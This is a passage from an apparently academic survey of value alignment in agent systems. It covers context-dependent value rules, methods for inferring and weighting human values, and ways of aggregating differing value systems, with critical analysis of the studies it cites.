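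The resident also cannot see why the vehicle is there. On a school day, both rule B (always the ring road) and rule C (the ring road in school hours only) would send it that way. The short road might also be closed, or the vehicle might be on its way to a charger. Watching the fleet in the evening would help distinguish the two rules, because under rule C the vehicles would be back on the short road.

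The council's later decisions might reveal why it adopted rule C, though watching the vehicles would not. If the council dropped the rule after the fleet switched to silent vehicles, it had probably adopted the rule because of noise.

A child who crosses the short road at noon is equally safe whatever the council's reason for the rule, but the reason affects how the council would revise it. If its concern was noise, the council might let silent vehicles past the school again, which would put children back in danger.

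### Choosing the contexts

The council could try to end these disputes by announcing in advance that taking the ring road during school hours counts as promoting safety. Residents could then check each trip against a timetable, but they might still disagree about whether a summer course or a Saturday fair at the school takes place during school hours. The council could add a rule for such cases, though the terms of that rule might need further rules. In practice it can stop adding rules when nobody disputes the remaining terms, but it cannot know beforehand when that will be.

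Where a context begins and ends can also involve a trade-off. If school hours begin at 7:30 instead of 8:00, the rule protects children who arrive early, but each delivery in that half hour uses an extra 1.0 kWh. A resident who objected to the extra energy use would have to object to the definition of school hours.

Separate contexts may also clash. Suppose the sprinkler has one context for rain, which removes the ranking of functioning above conservation, and another for new seedlings, which requires it. When it rains on seedlings, both contexts are active, and neither is more specific than the other. CAVA cannot combine them, so the designer has to foresee the clash and prevent it, for example by limiting the rain context to gardens without seedlings. With ten true-or-false conditions, the designer has to find the clashes among 1,024 combinations, though most combinations will cause none.

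Stating contexts in advance therefore moves much of the problem to the choice of contexts. This is still useful, because people can argue about a general rule in public before anyone suffers from a particular decision. Professions have done this with honesty. A doctor may sometimes withhold the truth to protect a patient. A lawyer must not knowingly mislead a court, even to protect a client, but has no equivalent duty to volunteer uncomfortable truths to that client. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi could test language models on such differences because professional and regulatory bodies had written them down. They drew on 24 documents and had to exclude from their scores any scenario for which the documents supported no single answer. A city with a new delivery fleet has no comparable tradition to rely on.

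The council also has to choose between contexts that are easy to check and contexts that fit the value closely. "In school hours" is easy to check but a poor guide on the day of a fair. "When children are near the short road" is much closer to what the council cares about, but a vehicle has to choose its route at the depot, before it can see the school. A camera at the school gate could send the information ahead, though parents might object on privacy grounds.

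Designers may not have to list every context by hand. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) proposes a model that learns from examples how value systems depend on context. Someone still has to provide the examples, though, and anyone who marks the Saturday detour as safe has already decided how much a near-miss on the ring road counts.

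## Learning values from judgements and behaviour

Designers can try to learn from people which values an action serves and how much each value matters, instead of stipulating the answers. The evidence can be what people write, how they judge cases or what they choose. Researchers call this value inference. Tzeng and Dignum credit Enrico Liscio and colleagues with dividing it into three steps:

1. Value identification finds the values that matter in a context.
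2. Value system estimation finds how much each of them matters to a particular person.
3. Value system aggregation merges the estimates for individuals into a value system for a group.

Before a program can estimate numerical weights, it also needs a measure of each value, and people's judgements can supply that too.

### Finding the values that matter

Schwartz's ten values apply almost everywhere, but many of them have little to do with a given decision. Someone asked about local energy policy may find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction. To find out whether such context-specific values work better, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022), in *What values should an agent align with?*, developed a method called Axies, after the Greek word for values. People read opinions and infer the values behind them, while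 software decides what they read next:

- In the exploration phase, each annotator reads one opinion at a time and notes any value behind it, with keywords. A language model turns opinions and values into vectors. The program then picks the opinion farthest from those the group has already seen and from the values the annotator has already noted. Annotators therefore meet a wide range of views without reading everything, and they stop when new opinions no longer change their lists.
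- In the consolidation phase, the group pools its lists. The program presents the most similar pair of values first, and the annotators merge the two, reword them or leave them alone. At the end they write a goal that defines each value.

People can express a value in an opinion without naming it. For example, one Dutch citizen wrote that loneliness kills more people than the coronavirus, and an annotator might note "mental health" as the value behind this opinion.

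Six researchers who worked on values tried the method in two groups of three. They applied it to Dutch opinions from spring 2020, with 59,461 on lifting Covid-19 restrictions and 3,221 on one municipality's energy policy. Exploration took each annotator a little over an hour per context, and consolidation took each group about two hours. The groups found ten and nine values for Covid, and fourteen and thirteen for energy.

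One group listed sustainability among its energy values. The other listed "nature and landscape" but nothing called sustainability, and neither listed safety. A method that starts from opinions finds the values people write about, so it may miss those that everybody takes for granted. For example, if a city collected opinions about its delivery fleet, most might be about late parcels.

Liscio and colleagues then compared the four lists with Schwartz's. Two policy experts rated how much it would help a policy-maker to know citizens' preferences about each value. Their agreement, measured by an intraclass correlation that is 1 when raters agree perfectly, was 0.68, and it rose to 0.74 after they discussed their differences and rated the values again. The experts found the Covid values much more useful for Covid policy than the energy values or Schwartz's, and the energy values much more useful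 for energy policy than the other two.

In another experiment, 72 online workers labelled opinions with values from one of the lists. They used the context-specific values more often than Schwartz's, and they agreed more about when to use them. Average agreement on Schwartz's values was poor by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, and only two of the ten reached a fair level. Many context-specific values reached a fair level, and some a substantial one. However, Schwartz's values were clearer than the energy values and about as clear as the Covid ones.

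Liscio and colleagues conclude that context-specific values suit practical applications better. The evidence supports this for the two contexts they tried, although the annotators and experts were all highly educated, aged 20 to 35 and living in the Netherlands. Their claim that different groups produce consistent lists is weaker, because they counted two lists as consistent if each value in one shared even one labelled opinion with some value in the other. Agreement was also low for every list, so a program trained on these workers' labels would be learning from very noisy data.

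### Doctors and nurses judge cases

A list of values does not show when an action promotes one of them. *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, by Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, describes a study with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona meant to learn this from clinicians. The study covers the four principles that dominate medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice.

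The researchers began with several months of discussion with three doctors. This was slow, and the result could reflect only three people's views, but it did show what a formula for each principle might contain:

- Beneficence and non-maleficence depend on how the patient's state changes. Thirteen variables describe that state, including frailty, pain and the ability to live independently.
- Autonomy depends on whether the medical team keeps certain norms. The team must inform patients, respect their wishes and not pressure them.
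- Justice depends on how other patients fare, and the researchers found no variables for it.

To reach more clinicians, they designed a questionnaire. From 75 real cases, they planned to pick those in which principles might conflict and vary the relevant details to produce 150 realistic cases. Ten doctors and nurses would each first predict how an action would change the patient's state in 15 cases. Each would then judge 45 other cases, marking every principle as promoted, demoted or not affected, so that three people would judge each case.

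An algorithm would then search for a formula that predicts the answers for each principle. It builds candidates from the variables, whole numbers and the four arithmetic operations, scores each by its fit minus a penalty for every operation, and keeps and alters the better ones. The penalty favours short formulas that people can read. As published, the building blocks also include the clinician's answer, which would fit perfectly with no operations, so the program has to exclude it.

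The search is limited to what the variables record. The three variables for autonomy cover whether patients understand their instructions, whether the team has told them about the treatments and whether they decided without pressure. None records whether the team followed the decision. If a well-informed patient freely refused surgery and the surgeon operated anyway, all three variables would be the same as if the patient had consented, so no formula built from them could distinguish the two cases.

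Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also expect the diagnosis to make no difference to these judgements once the patient's state is known. The second questionnaire cannot test this because it leaves out the diagnosis. Showing the diagnosis to half of the participants would make such a test possible.

Osman later described the study as still under way. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, explains how a program could use the learned definitions but reports no answers from clinicians. For each type of patient, the program would offer all the "Pareto-optimal" actions, those that no alternative beats on one principle without doing worse on another. A clinician would choose one, and the program would make it obligatory for that type of patient.

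The paper states that the resulting protocol aligns with all four principles by construction, but this does not follow, because a Pareto-optimal action can be very bad by one of them. In the invented delivery fleet, all three rules are Pareto-optimal, including rule A, which always takes the short road past the school and leads to the most near-misses. The clinician's choice therefore still settles the conflict between the principles.

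### From comparisons to weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) assume that the relevant values are already known. Their program first uses experts' comparisons to learn how to measure each value, then uses each agent's behaviour to learn how much weight that agent gives each value.

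For the measures, an expert compares two sequences of actions, such as two car trips, by one value at a time. The expert gives a number y between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the trips are equally good by that value and a number near 1 means that the first is far better. The program interprets the number as

$$y=\frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)}+e^{A(\tau')}}$$

where A(τ) is the score of the first trip and A(τ′) the score of the second. A trip's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. A neural network starts with arbitrary scores for the steps and adjusts them until they reproduce the experts' numbers as closely as possible.

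In the paper's example, a driver can go through a congested city centre or take a slightly slower highway:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

The highway's lead of 0.8 on sustainability corresponds to a y of about 0.69. The size of the lead matters as well as its direction. A driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability scores the centre at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, so takes the highway. If the lead were only 0.4, the same driver would go through the centre. If an expert said only that the highway was more sustainable, the program could not distinguish these two cases.

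Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if the comparisons give exact numbers and a chain of them connects all the trips, scores that fit the numbers perfectly differ from the true ones only by a constant. The constant does not change any preference between those trips. Few people could say that one trip is better to degree 0.69, so the researchers suggest having them rate each trip on a scale and calculating y from the ratings. A lead of one point then always gives a y of 0.73, but a point of safety need not be as large as a point of sustainability. If raters spread their sustainability ratings twice as widely, the program will find half the weight for sustainability. Its predictions will be the same, but anyone who reads the weight as the importance of the value will be misled.

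To find the weights, the program uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it. The program repeats four steps:

1. Take a set of weights, arbitrary at first.
2. Work out how an agent with these weights would behave.
3. Compare how often this agent and the observed agent take each action in each state.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

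The method assumes that an agent adds up its values using fixed, non-negative weights and considers anything else only to break ties. It also assumes that everyone means the same thing by each value. The single mothers and the volunteers who used uHelp meant different things by fairness, so they would need separate measures of it.

### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents whose weights they had set. In the first test, a simulation with 1,200 states, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people, containing the fire and preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. With 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned measures reproduced about 99% of the true preferences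 between random pairs of action sequences. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones.

The second test uses 714 road segments from Shanghai and three values. Sustainability depends on fuel and efficiency on time, while comfort is higher on slower roads. Safety is not included. With 7,000 comparisons for each value, the program learned the measures almost perfectly. It also found weights that led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, for all ten simulated types of driver. Yet some of these weights were wrong:

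| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

The last column concerns random pairs of trips, including bad ones that no driver in the simulation would take.

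Both tests were easier than real life. The comparisons came from the true scores, so they contained no human error. When learning the weights, the program also had each agent's complete policy, whereas an observer of real drivers would see only a limited number of trips. The researchers have tried a related method on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on real sequences of choices. The tests show that the method works with nearly perfect information, but not how much human data it would need.

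### When two values always go together

The driver in the second row of the table does not care about fuel at all, yet the program gave sustainability a weight of 0.148. The program could not infer the correct weight from the driver's routes, because the faster roads in this network also use less fuel. A driver who only wants to save time may take exactly the same routes as one who also wants to save some fuel. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations fit the data equally well, so there is no way to tell from the data which one is right.

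The error does no harm as long as the roads don't change. But suppose the city opens a new road that improves a trip's efficiency score by 0.1, worsens its sustainability score by 0.4 and leaves comfort unchanged. The driver gains 0.067 under the true weights and takes the new road. The program, using the learned weights, calculates a loss of about 0.015 and predicts that the driver will take the old route.

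The invented delivery fleet shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the city has chosen rule C (the ring road in school hours only), and an observer wants to know whether it did so for safety or for quiet classrooms. Compared with rule A, rule C uses an extra 3,000 kWh per 10,000 trips. It prevents five near-misses and keeps 3,000 vehicles away from the classrooms during lessons. Let s be the energy in kWh that the city would use to prevent one near-miss, and q the energy it would use to keep one vehicle away from the classrooms. If the city chose C over A because of these effects, then

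$$5s+3{,}000\,q\;\ge\;3{,}000$$

A city that cares only about safety (s = 600, q = 0) and a city that cares only about noise (s = 0, q = 1) both satisfy this. The choice of C over rule B (always the ring road) adds only that s is at most 7,000, because B's extra detours happen when there are no lessons to disturb. Every detour under rule C is both safer and quieter, so ten more years of trips would give the same two inequalities.

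To separate the values, the observer needs a case in which they come apart:

- With silent vehicles, q would no longer matter, so a city that still preferred C to A would have to set s at 600 or more.
- On an exam day, when all the pupils stay indoors, the short road is less dangerous but noise matters more than usual. Sending the vehicles past the school on such days would suggest that the city cares mainly about safety.
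- The observer could also ask the council to compare imaginary trips that differ in noise but not in danger. The hospital study creates cases in a similar way, by changing selected details of a patient's state.

Researchers can easily write imaginary cases that separate any two values, but people may answer differently from how they would act, especially if one answer sounds more respectable. For example, a council might say it cares only about the children. Real choices avoid this problem, but an observer may wait years for an informative one.

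Even if noise did not matter, choosing C would show only that s lies between 600 and 7,000. Another option can narrow the range. Suppose the vehicles could also take the ring road on evenings with school events, which would raise energy use to 2.4 kWh per trip and cut near-misses to 2.5. This change would use 2,000 kWh for each near-miss it prevents, so s must be at least 2,000 if the city adopts it and at most 2,000 if the city refuses.

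Watching good choices also reveals little about how an agent ranks the options it rejects. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give the example of an agent that always picks *a* over *b* and *c*, so an observer can't tell whether it prefers *b* or *c*. They therefore learn their measures from comparisons that include poor trips.

### When values change

An accurate estimate of people's values can go out of date. Tzeng and Dignum point out that culture, society, major experiences and people's own behaviour all change their values. If awareness of environmental problems grows, for example, a system may have to give sustainability more weight. The measure of a value can also become obsolete. Energy per trip would be a poorer indicator of sustainability if the city's electricity came entirely from wind.

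An agent can depart from its past behaviour without changing its values. Tzeng and Dignum describe an employee who values honesty but withholds information from a client during negotiations because a manager asks for it. A program that used data from only that week might infer that the employee no longer valued honesty. A change of context can lead to the same error. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention agents that generally prefer efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. If a driver with these preferences moved from the country to a city, the program might misclassify the switch as a change of value system.

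A program could give all past evidence equal weight, which would protect it against such mistakes but make it slow to adapt when values change. If values changed after two years of stable behaviour, 80% of the program's evidence six months later would still reflect the old values. Discarding everything older than six months would solve that problem but would also lose rare, informative events, such as the exam days.

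Researchers have suggested several ways to handle changing values. Tzeng and Dignum want systems that reason about values over long periods and adjust the weights in response to context, users' input and observed outcomes. Liscio and colleagues suggest that designers can repeat Axies, with evaluations between rounds, which would also find values missing from the first list. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that a fixed dataset cannot keep up with changing values and propose active learning, in which a program selects the questions whose answers would be most informative.

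These remedies are still proposals, and Van de Poel warned of a risk in automatic adjustment: agents that can adapt can also drift away from the values their designers gave them. A fleet that adjusted its own weights could come to allow more near-misses without anyone deciding that it should. It would be safer for the program to report that its estimate seems out of date and for the council to approve any new weights.

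Asking questions can also reveal a change of values that may not show in behaviour. Suppose the council would once have used 1,000 kWh to prevent a near-miss and would now use 3,000. Rule C is best at both rates, so the vehicles' routes stay the same and an observer can't detect the change. But if roadworks forced the fleet to use one road all day, the council would now prefer the ring road, because its rate has risen past the point where A and B tie, at about 1,700 kWh. A program that relied on the old estimate would send every vehicle past the school. It could avoid this by asking the council once a year which road it would choose if only one were open.

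## Agents and people who rank values differently

Even after a council decides how much weight to give safety and sustainability, it still governs residents who weigh them differently. An agent whose actions affect several people faces a similar problem. These differences influence whether people accept a norm, and they raise the question of whose value system should be used to choose norms.

### A smoking ban in different societies

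Several European countries banned smoking in bars in the 2000s, with very different results. Dechesne and Dignum (2011), in *No Smoking Here*, simulated a café before and after such a ban to see how the outcome depends on people's attitudes to rules. They distinguish three types of norm:

- Legal norms come from a governing body and apply to the whole society.
- Social norms emerge among people. In the simulation, they are whatever most of the people in the café prefer.
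- Private norms are an agent's own standards, which it has developed through experience.

Each type of norm appeals to a different value: compliance, conformity or consistency. In the simulation, each agent follows only one type. Lawful agents obey the ban, social agents go along with the others in the café, and private agents do what they think is right. Half of the agents, chosen at random, favour smoking.

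Dechesne and Dignum tried 12 mixtures of these agents. When more than half were lawful, the café gained customers after the ban, because non-smokers could rely on clean air. When most were social, it usually lost customers. Non-smokers left because of the smoke, and lawful agents left because nobody upheld the law. Each time a non-smoker leaves, smokers make up a larger share of the remaining customers, and the social agents follow the smokers' lead. A ban can therefore fail even if half the population dislikes smoking.

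This result follows fairly directly from the assumption that each agent obeys a single type of norm. Dechesne and Dignum also outline a richer model in which agents rank all three types, which gives six personalities. An "authoritarian", for example, puts legal norms first and private norms last, and an "anarchist" does the reverse. A culture is a mixture of personalities. They wanted to test this by comparing Ireland with the Netherlands, but Ireland banned smoking completely, while Dutch cafés could set up separate smoking areas without service. A difference in behaviour might therefore have come from the laws rather than from culture.

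SEMIRA, a related European project, compared the smoking bans in Italy, Portugal and the Netherlands. Its report, *Simulating the Emergent Impact of Regulations Across cultures*, describes a model called Ban Bar, in which agents hold values that bear on smoking itself. Each agent has four drives: a craving for nicotine, a limited tolerance of smoke, a need to belong and a need for comfort. It also ranks four values: health, hedonism, individualism and equality. Some actions help one drive and harm another. Smoking outdoors, for instance, avoids complaints but is less comfortable. The agent's ranking of values settles such conflicts, and all members of a culture share a ranking. The report states that differences in motivation significantly changed how the whole group responded, but it gives no figures.

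In the project's survey data for 2009, 87% of Dutch respondents had seen people smoking inside a bar, compared with 39% in Portugal and 13% in Italy. Support for a ban before its introduction had been highest in Italy and lowest in the Netherlands. One would expect this order if people's values affect compliance, but three countries are weak evidence, and some of the smoking that Dutch respondents saw may have been legal.

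SEMIRA also found that strong support for the ban grew in all three countries after it took effect. A government that consulted people only beforehand would have underestimated how many would eventually support the norm.

### A phone app with two people to consider

Even when everyone accepts the relevant norms, an agent may have to choose between people with different priorities. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework for personal agents that serve one main user but also consider others affected by their actions.

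One example is an app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, has promised his mother, Grace, to let her know where he is when he is away. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who forbids him to share Harold's location publicly. Frank cares most about pleasure and social recognition, and Harold cares most about privacy. The app can share their location with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace.

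To choose, the agent uses an adapted version of VIKOR, a method for decisions with several criteria. Each person's values count separately, so Frank's privacy and Harold's privacy are two different criteria. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It rates how far each option promotes each criterion, taking norms and sanctions into account.
2. It calculates each option's loss on each criterion. This is the option's distance from the best option, divided by the distance between the best and the worst, times the criterion's weight.
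3. It adds up an option's losses to get S, and takes the largest single loss as R.
4. It rescales S and R so that the lowest value among the options becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and combines them into a score Q:

$$Q=k\,\frac{S-S_{\min}}{S_{\max}-S_{\min}}+(1-k)\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

The agent chooses the option with the lowest Q. But if that option's lead is small and it does not also have the lowest S and R, the agent may choose any option whose Q is nearly as low. The number k, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the total loss and the largest single loss.

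In the example, Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each, and everything else has 1. The table shows the losses, except for criteria on which the options do not differ. Ajmeri and colleagues set k at 0.5.

| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
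| Common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Grace only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0.17 |

The total loss alone would favour sharing with everyone, but adding R makes the app share only with Grace.

Ajmeri and colleagues introduce R to reflect the philosopher John Rawls's view that a just society improves the position of its worst-off members. In their formula, however, R is the largest loss on a single value, not the largest loss to a person. Sharing only with Grace gives Frank a total loss of 5, while sharing with everyone gives Harold a total loss of 4. If R measured each person's total loss, sharing with everyone would have both the lowest S and the joint lowest R, so it would win. The method protects Harold because his loss falls on one value, while Frank's is spread over three. One could defend this because Harold explicitly objected, but that is a different reason from protecting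 whoever loses most.

People can also gain by exaggerating how much they care about a value. If Frank claimed a weight of 5 for pleasure instead of 2, the app would share his and Harold's location with everyone. Ajmeri and colleagues acknowledge that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, and suggest that sanctions could help.

To test the Elessar framework, researchers surveyed 58 students, 81% of them men, about privacy and about who they would share their location with in eight situations, such as studying in a library, visiting a bar with a fake ID or being stuck in a hurricane. They then simulated 580 agents, ten for each student, over 2,000 steps, and ran the simulation three times. They compared Elessar with three simpler strategies: following only the main user's preferences, choosing the most restrictive policy that anyone's preferences supported, and choosing the most common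 one.

| Strategy | Average experience | Worst experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Main user only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Most restrictive | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Most common | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Experience is a weighted sum of how well a decision serves someone's values. Fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off agents over a period.

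The most restrictive strategy produced the worst experiences even though it seems cautious, probably because secrecy can endanger people. At least one student wanted everyone to know their location in a hurricane, for security.

Elessar also had the best worst-case result in societies dominated by privacy-conscious or by carefree users. Its average was the highest except among carefree users, where it averaged 1.383 and choosing the most common policy averaged 1.387.

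Ajmeri and colleagues describe choosing the most common policy as a way to maximise utility, but this is a majority vote, which ignores how strongly people care. That may be why this strategy had a lower average than Elessar in the mixed society. The experiment doesn't include a strategy that minimises only the total loss S, so it is unclear how much of Elessar's advantage comes from limiting the largest loss and how much from taking the strength of preferences into account.

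### Learning to help the worst-off

Elessar starts from people's existing preferences. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) see a risk in this, because if a society's customs exploit some of its members, agents that learn from those customs will continue the exploitation. The existence of a custom does not make it right, so they built Rawls's principle into their agents, called RAWL·E, by rewarding them for improving the position of the worst-off.

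They tested the agents in two simulations where four agents gather berries on a grid. In the "capabilities" version, tall agents can harvest only from trees and short ones only from the ground. In the "allotment" version, each agent has its own plot, and some plots yield more than others. An agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent. Its health falls over time and rises when it eats. Its well-being is the number of days it could survive on its health and the berries it carries.

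The agents learn by trial and error, with these rewards among others:

| Event | Ordinary agents | RAWL·E agents |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a berry | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Throwing a berry to another agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raising the lowest well-being | 0 | 0.4 |
| Failing to raise it when possible | 0 | −0.4 |

An ordinary agent therefore receives a larger immediate reward for eating a berry than for giving it away. A RAWL·E agent receives 0.9 for throwing a berry when this helps the worst-off agent, but only 0.8 or 0.4 for eating it while another agent is worst off.

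A behaviour becomes a norm once 90% of the agents adopt it, which in a group of four means all of them. One such norm was to throw a berry if one's health is high, one has a medium number of berries and a neighbour is doing badly. RAWL·E agents developed more norms of this kind and used them more often. The table shows averages over 2,000 runs:

| Measure | Capabilities, ordinary | Capabilities, RAWL·E | Allotment, ordinary | Allotment, RAWL·E |
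|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Length of run, at most 50 steps | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off agents clearly did better. They did not eat significantly more berries, so the improvement probably came largely from the berries they carried in reserve. Woodgate and colleagues class the gain in survival as negligible.

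The published settings cannot exactly match the ones that produced these results. An agent that starts with a health of 5.0 and loses 0.01 per step would live for 500 steps without eating. A run ends early only if every agent dies, yet runs lasted fewer than 50 steps on average.

Woodgate and colleagues call a society more sustainable if its total well-being is higher and it survives longer. This is different from environmental sustainability, which their simulation could not test because a new berry grows whenever an agent eats one. If the agents instead fished in a lake they could empty, helping the hungriest might require catching more fish today and leaving fewer for next season.

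The agents in this experiment have different circumstances but the same values, because the designers decided that the worst-off come first. This prevents the agents from copying an unjust custom, but it relies on a principle that many philosophers dispute. A utilitarian, for example, would object that an agent earns the same 0.4 for saving a starving neighbour as for a barely noticeable improvement. Woodgate and colleagues accept that other principles may recommend other actions, and they suggest that future agents use several principles.

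### Merging value systems

A phone app can choose differently for each group of people, but a city needs one traffic rule for everybody. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) propose merging individual value systems into one that is as close as possible to all of them. Lera-Leri (2024) mentions medical teams, whose members often face ethical decisions together and may have different ethical perspectives.

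The method, ℓp-regression, measures closeness with a number p that the designer chooses. In the simplest case, each person i gives a value the weight wᵢ, and the merged weight is the number w that minimises

$$\sum_i |w_i-w|^p$$

If p is 1, only the sum of the distances matters. Raising p gives large distances more influence, and as p grows without limit, only the largest distance counts.

Suppose three stakeholders in the invented delivery fleet assign safety weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and each assigns the remaining weight to sustainability. Using the fleet's earlier scores, rule B (always the ring road) is best when the weight on safety is above about 0.81, and rule C (the ring road in school hours only) is best when it is between about 0.26 and 0.81.

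| p | Merged safety weight | Distance from each 0.9 | Distance from 0.3 | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 (the median) | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| 2 | 0.7 (the mean) | 0.2 | 0.4 | C |
| Without limit | 0.6 (the midpoint) | 0.3 | 0.3 | C |

The best rule changes from B to C when p is about 1.4, even though the roads and everyone's opinions stay the same. The choice of p is therefore a value judgement that determines how far a majority may ignore a minority.

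Both ends of the scale, the median and the midpoint, have drawbacks in large groups. If 501 residents choose 0.9 and 499 choose 0.3, the median is 0.9, so the minority has no influence. If 999 residents choose 0.9 and one chooses 0.3, the midpoint is still 0.6, so a single resident has as much influence as all the others together. The midpoint also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In the group of three, the third stakeholder could lower the midpoint to 0.45 by claiming a safety weight of 0. The same claim would lower the mean to 0.6 but leave the median at 0.9.

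Tzeng and Dignum describe the method as covering different ethical principles, such as maximum utility and maximum fairness. But the formula measures distances between people's weights, not how much they gain or lose from the resulting rule. The following table scores each rule by the stakeholders' own weights:

| Rule | Each stakeholder with 0.9 | Stakeholder with 0.3 | Sum for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
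| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 2.10 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.74 | 2.38 |

Minimising the total distance selects rule B, but rule C has the higher total score. Under C, the two safety-minded stakeholders each lose 0.08 compared with their favourite rule, while under B the third stakeholder loses 0.44. A utilitarian who cares about results would choose C if a point on this scale means the same for each person. Because the scores are weighted sums, the rule with the highest total score is always the one that scores highest under the mean weight, so p = 2 is the utilitarian choice here.

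Merging people's weights also works only if they mean the same thing by each value. The two uHelp groups mean different things by "fairness", so an average of their weights for it would represent neither group.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by grouping people with similar value systems and merging those systems only within each group. A route planner could then offer one route to drivers who want to save time and another to those who want to save fuel. This does not work for the fleet, because the same vehicles affect everyone near the school.

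### Judging a norm by someone else's values

Agents can also keep their own value systems and negotiate over norms. Montes, Osman and Sierra propose that an agent should then be able to assess a norm using another agent's value system as well as its own. The definition of alignment by Sierra and colleagues allows this because each preference between two states belongs to a particular agent. An agent can keep its model of what would happen under a norm and replace its own preferences with another agent's. Sierra and colleagues also define preferences for a group, which combine those of its members.

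Suppose software agents negotiate for the three stakeholders. The third stakeholder's agent has its client's ranking, which puts rule C first, rule A (always the short road) a close second and rule B far behind. If it has no information about the other stakeholders, it may open with A so that it has something to concede. If it scores the rules with their weights, it finds that A is almost worthless to them and that C is nearly as good as their favourite. It can then propose C immediately and give reasons that matter to them, for example that C is almost as safe as B.

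For this to work, the agent needs to know how the others measure each value as well as how much weight they give it. Suppose a parent with a safety weight of 0.9 counts each near-miss on the ring road five times, which makes rule B the worst of the three for that parent. An agent that knew only the weight might offer B as a generous concession.

An agent can understand another agent's values without caring about them. If it can work out the least the other will accept, it may offer exactly that. Understanding the other's values makes negotiations quicker and better informed, but a fair result also requires either roughly equal bargaining power or a principle such as those in Elessar and RAWL·E.

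### Whose values count

Tzeng and Dignum object that combining people's values is a normative and social-choice problem as well as an optimisation problem. It requires deciding whose values to include, which of them take priority and who makes these decisions. They give the example of a city planning how to use its land. Planners, developers, advocacy groups and residents explain their values, discuss a draft, give feedback and negotiate changes, and the planner then revises the draft. People may change their minds during such a process or discover an option that nobody had listed, and a formula that treats their initial weights as fixed doesn't allow for either.

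Designers can reply that every collective decision merges values somehow. Council meetings do it without setting a p, and people with the time to attend and the confidence to speak have more influence. A formula at least lets residents see how much their views counted. Tzeng and Dignum themselves think methods from social choice theory can help balance the interests of majorities and minorities, and that transparent merging helps people understand how a decision reflects their values. Lera-Leri and colleagues also leave p open, so they do not hide the political choice.

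This is a good reply as far as the merging itself goes. The calculation can even narrow the political question. Rule C is best for every p above about 1.4, so the council only needs to discuss whether the majority should prevail outright, not whether p should be 2 or 20. But it should settle this before anyone works out the results, because a council that already knows that p = 1 leads to rule B can choose its favourite rule and present it as the outcome of a method.

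The reply does not help decide who belongs on the list. Suppose the city also consults a delivery customer who gives safety a weight of 0.3, so the four weights are now 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. With p = 1, every merged weight between 0.3 and 0.9 is equally good, so the method no longer favours B over C. Whoever decides whether customers count as stakeholders can therefore decide the result. The schoolchildren may not be on the list, because nobody surveys them. Elessar has a similar gap, since it considers only the app's users, so a stranger whose location Frank gives away has no weight.

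Some preferences may also deserve no weight. A resident might want the vehicles kept out of his own street and sent through a poorer one, and a merging formula would count this wish like any other. Woodgate and colleagues observe that what people currently want may be unjust. The city could protect people the formula neglects by first excluding rules that violate a clear duty, as van de Poel recommends, and merging weights only to choose among the rest. A limit of 4 near-misses per 10,000 trips would then protect the children no matter who was on the list. The council would still need to justify the limit without relying on the same vote.

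Even a fair compromise may not last, because members join and leave and their values change. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues consider a system of people and technology to be in equilibrium when its norms align with its members' values, and they want methods to detect misalignment and restore equilibrium, either by refining the norms or by influencing the members' values.

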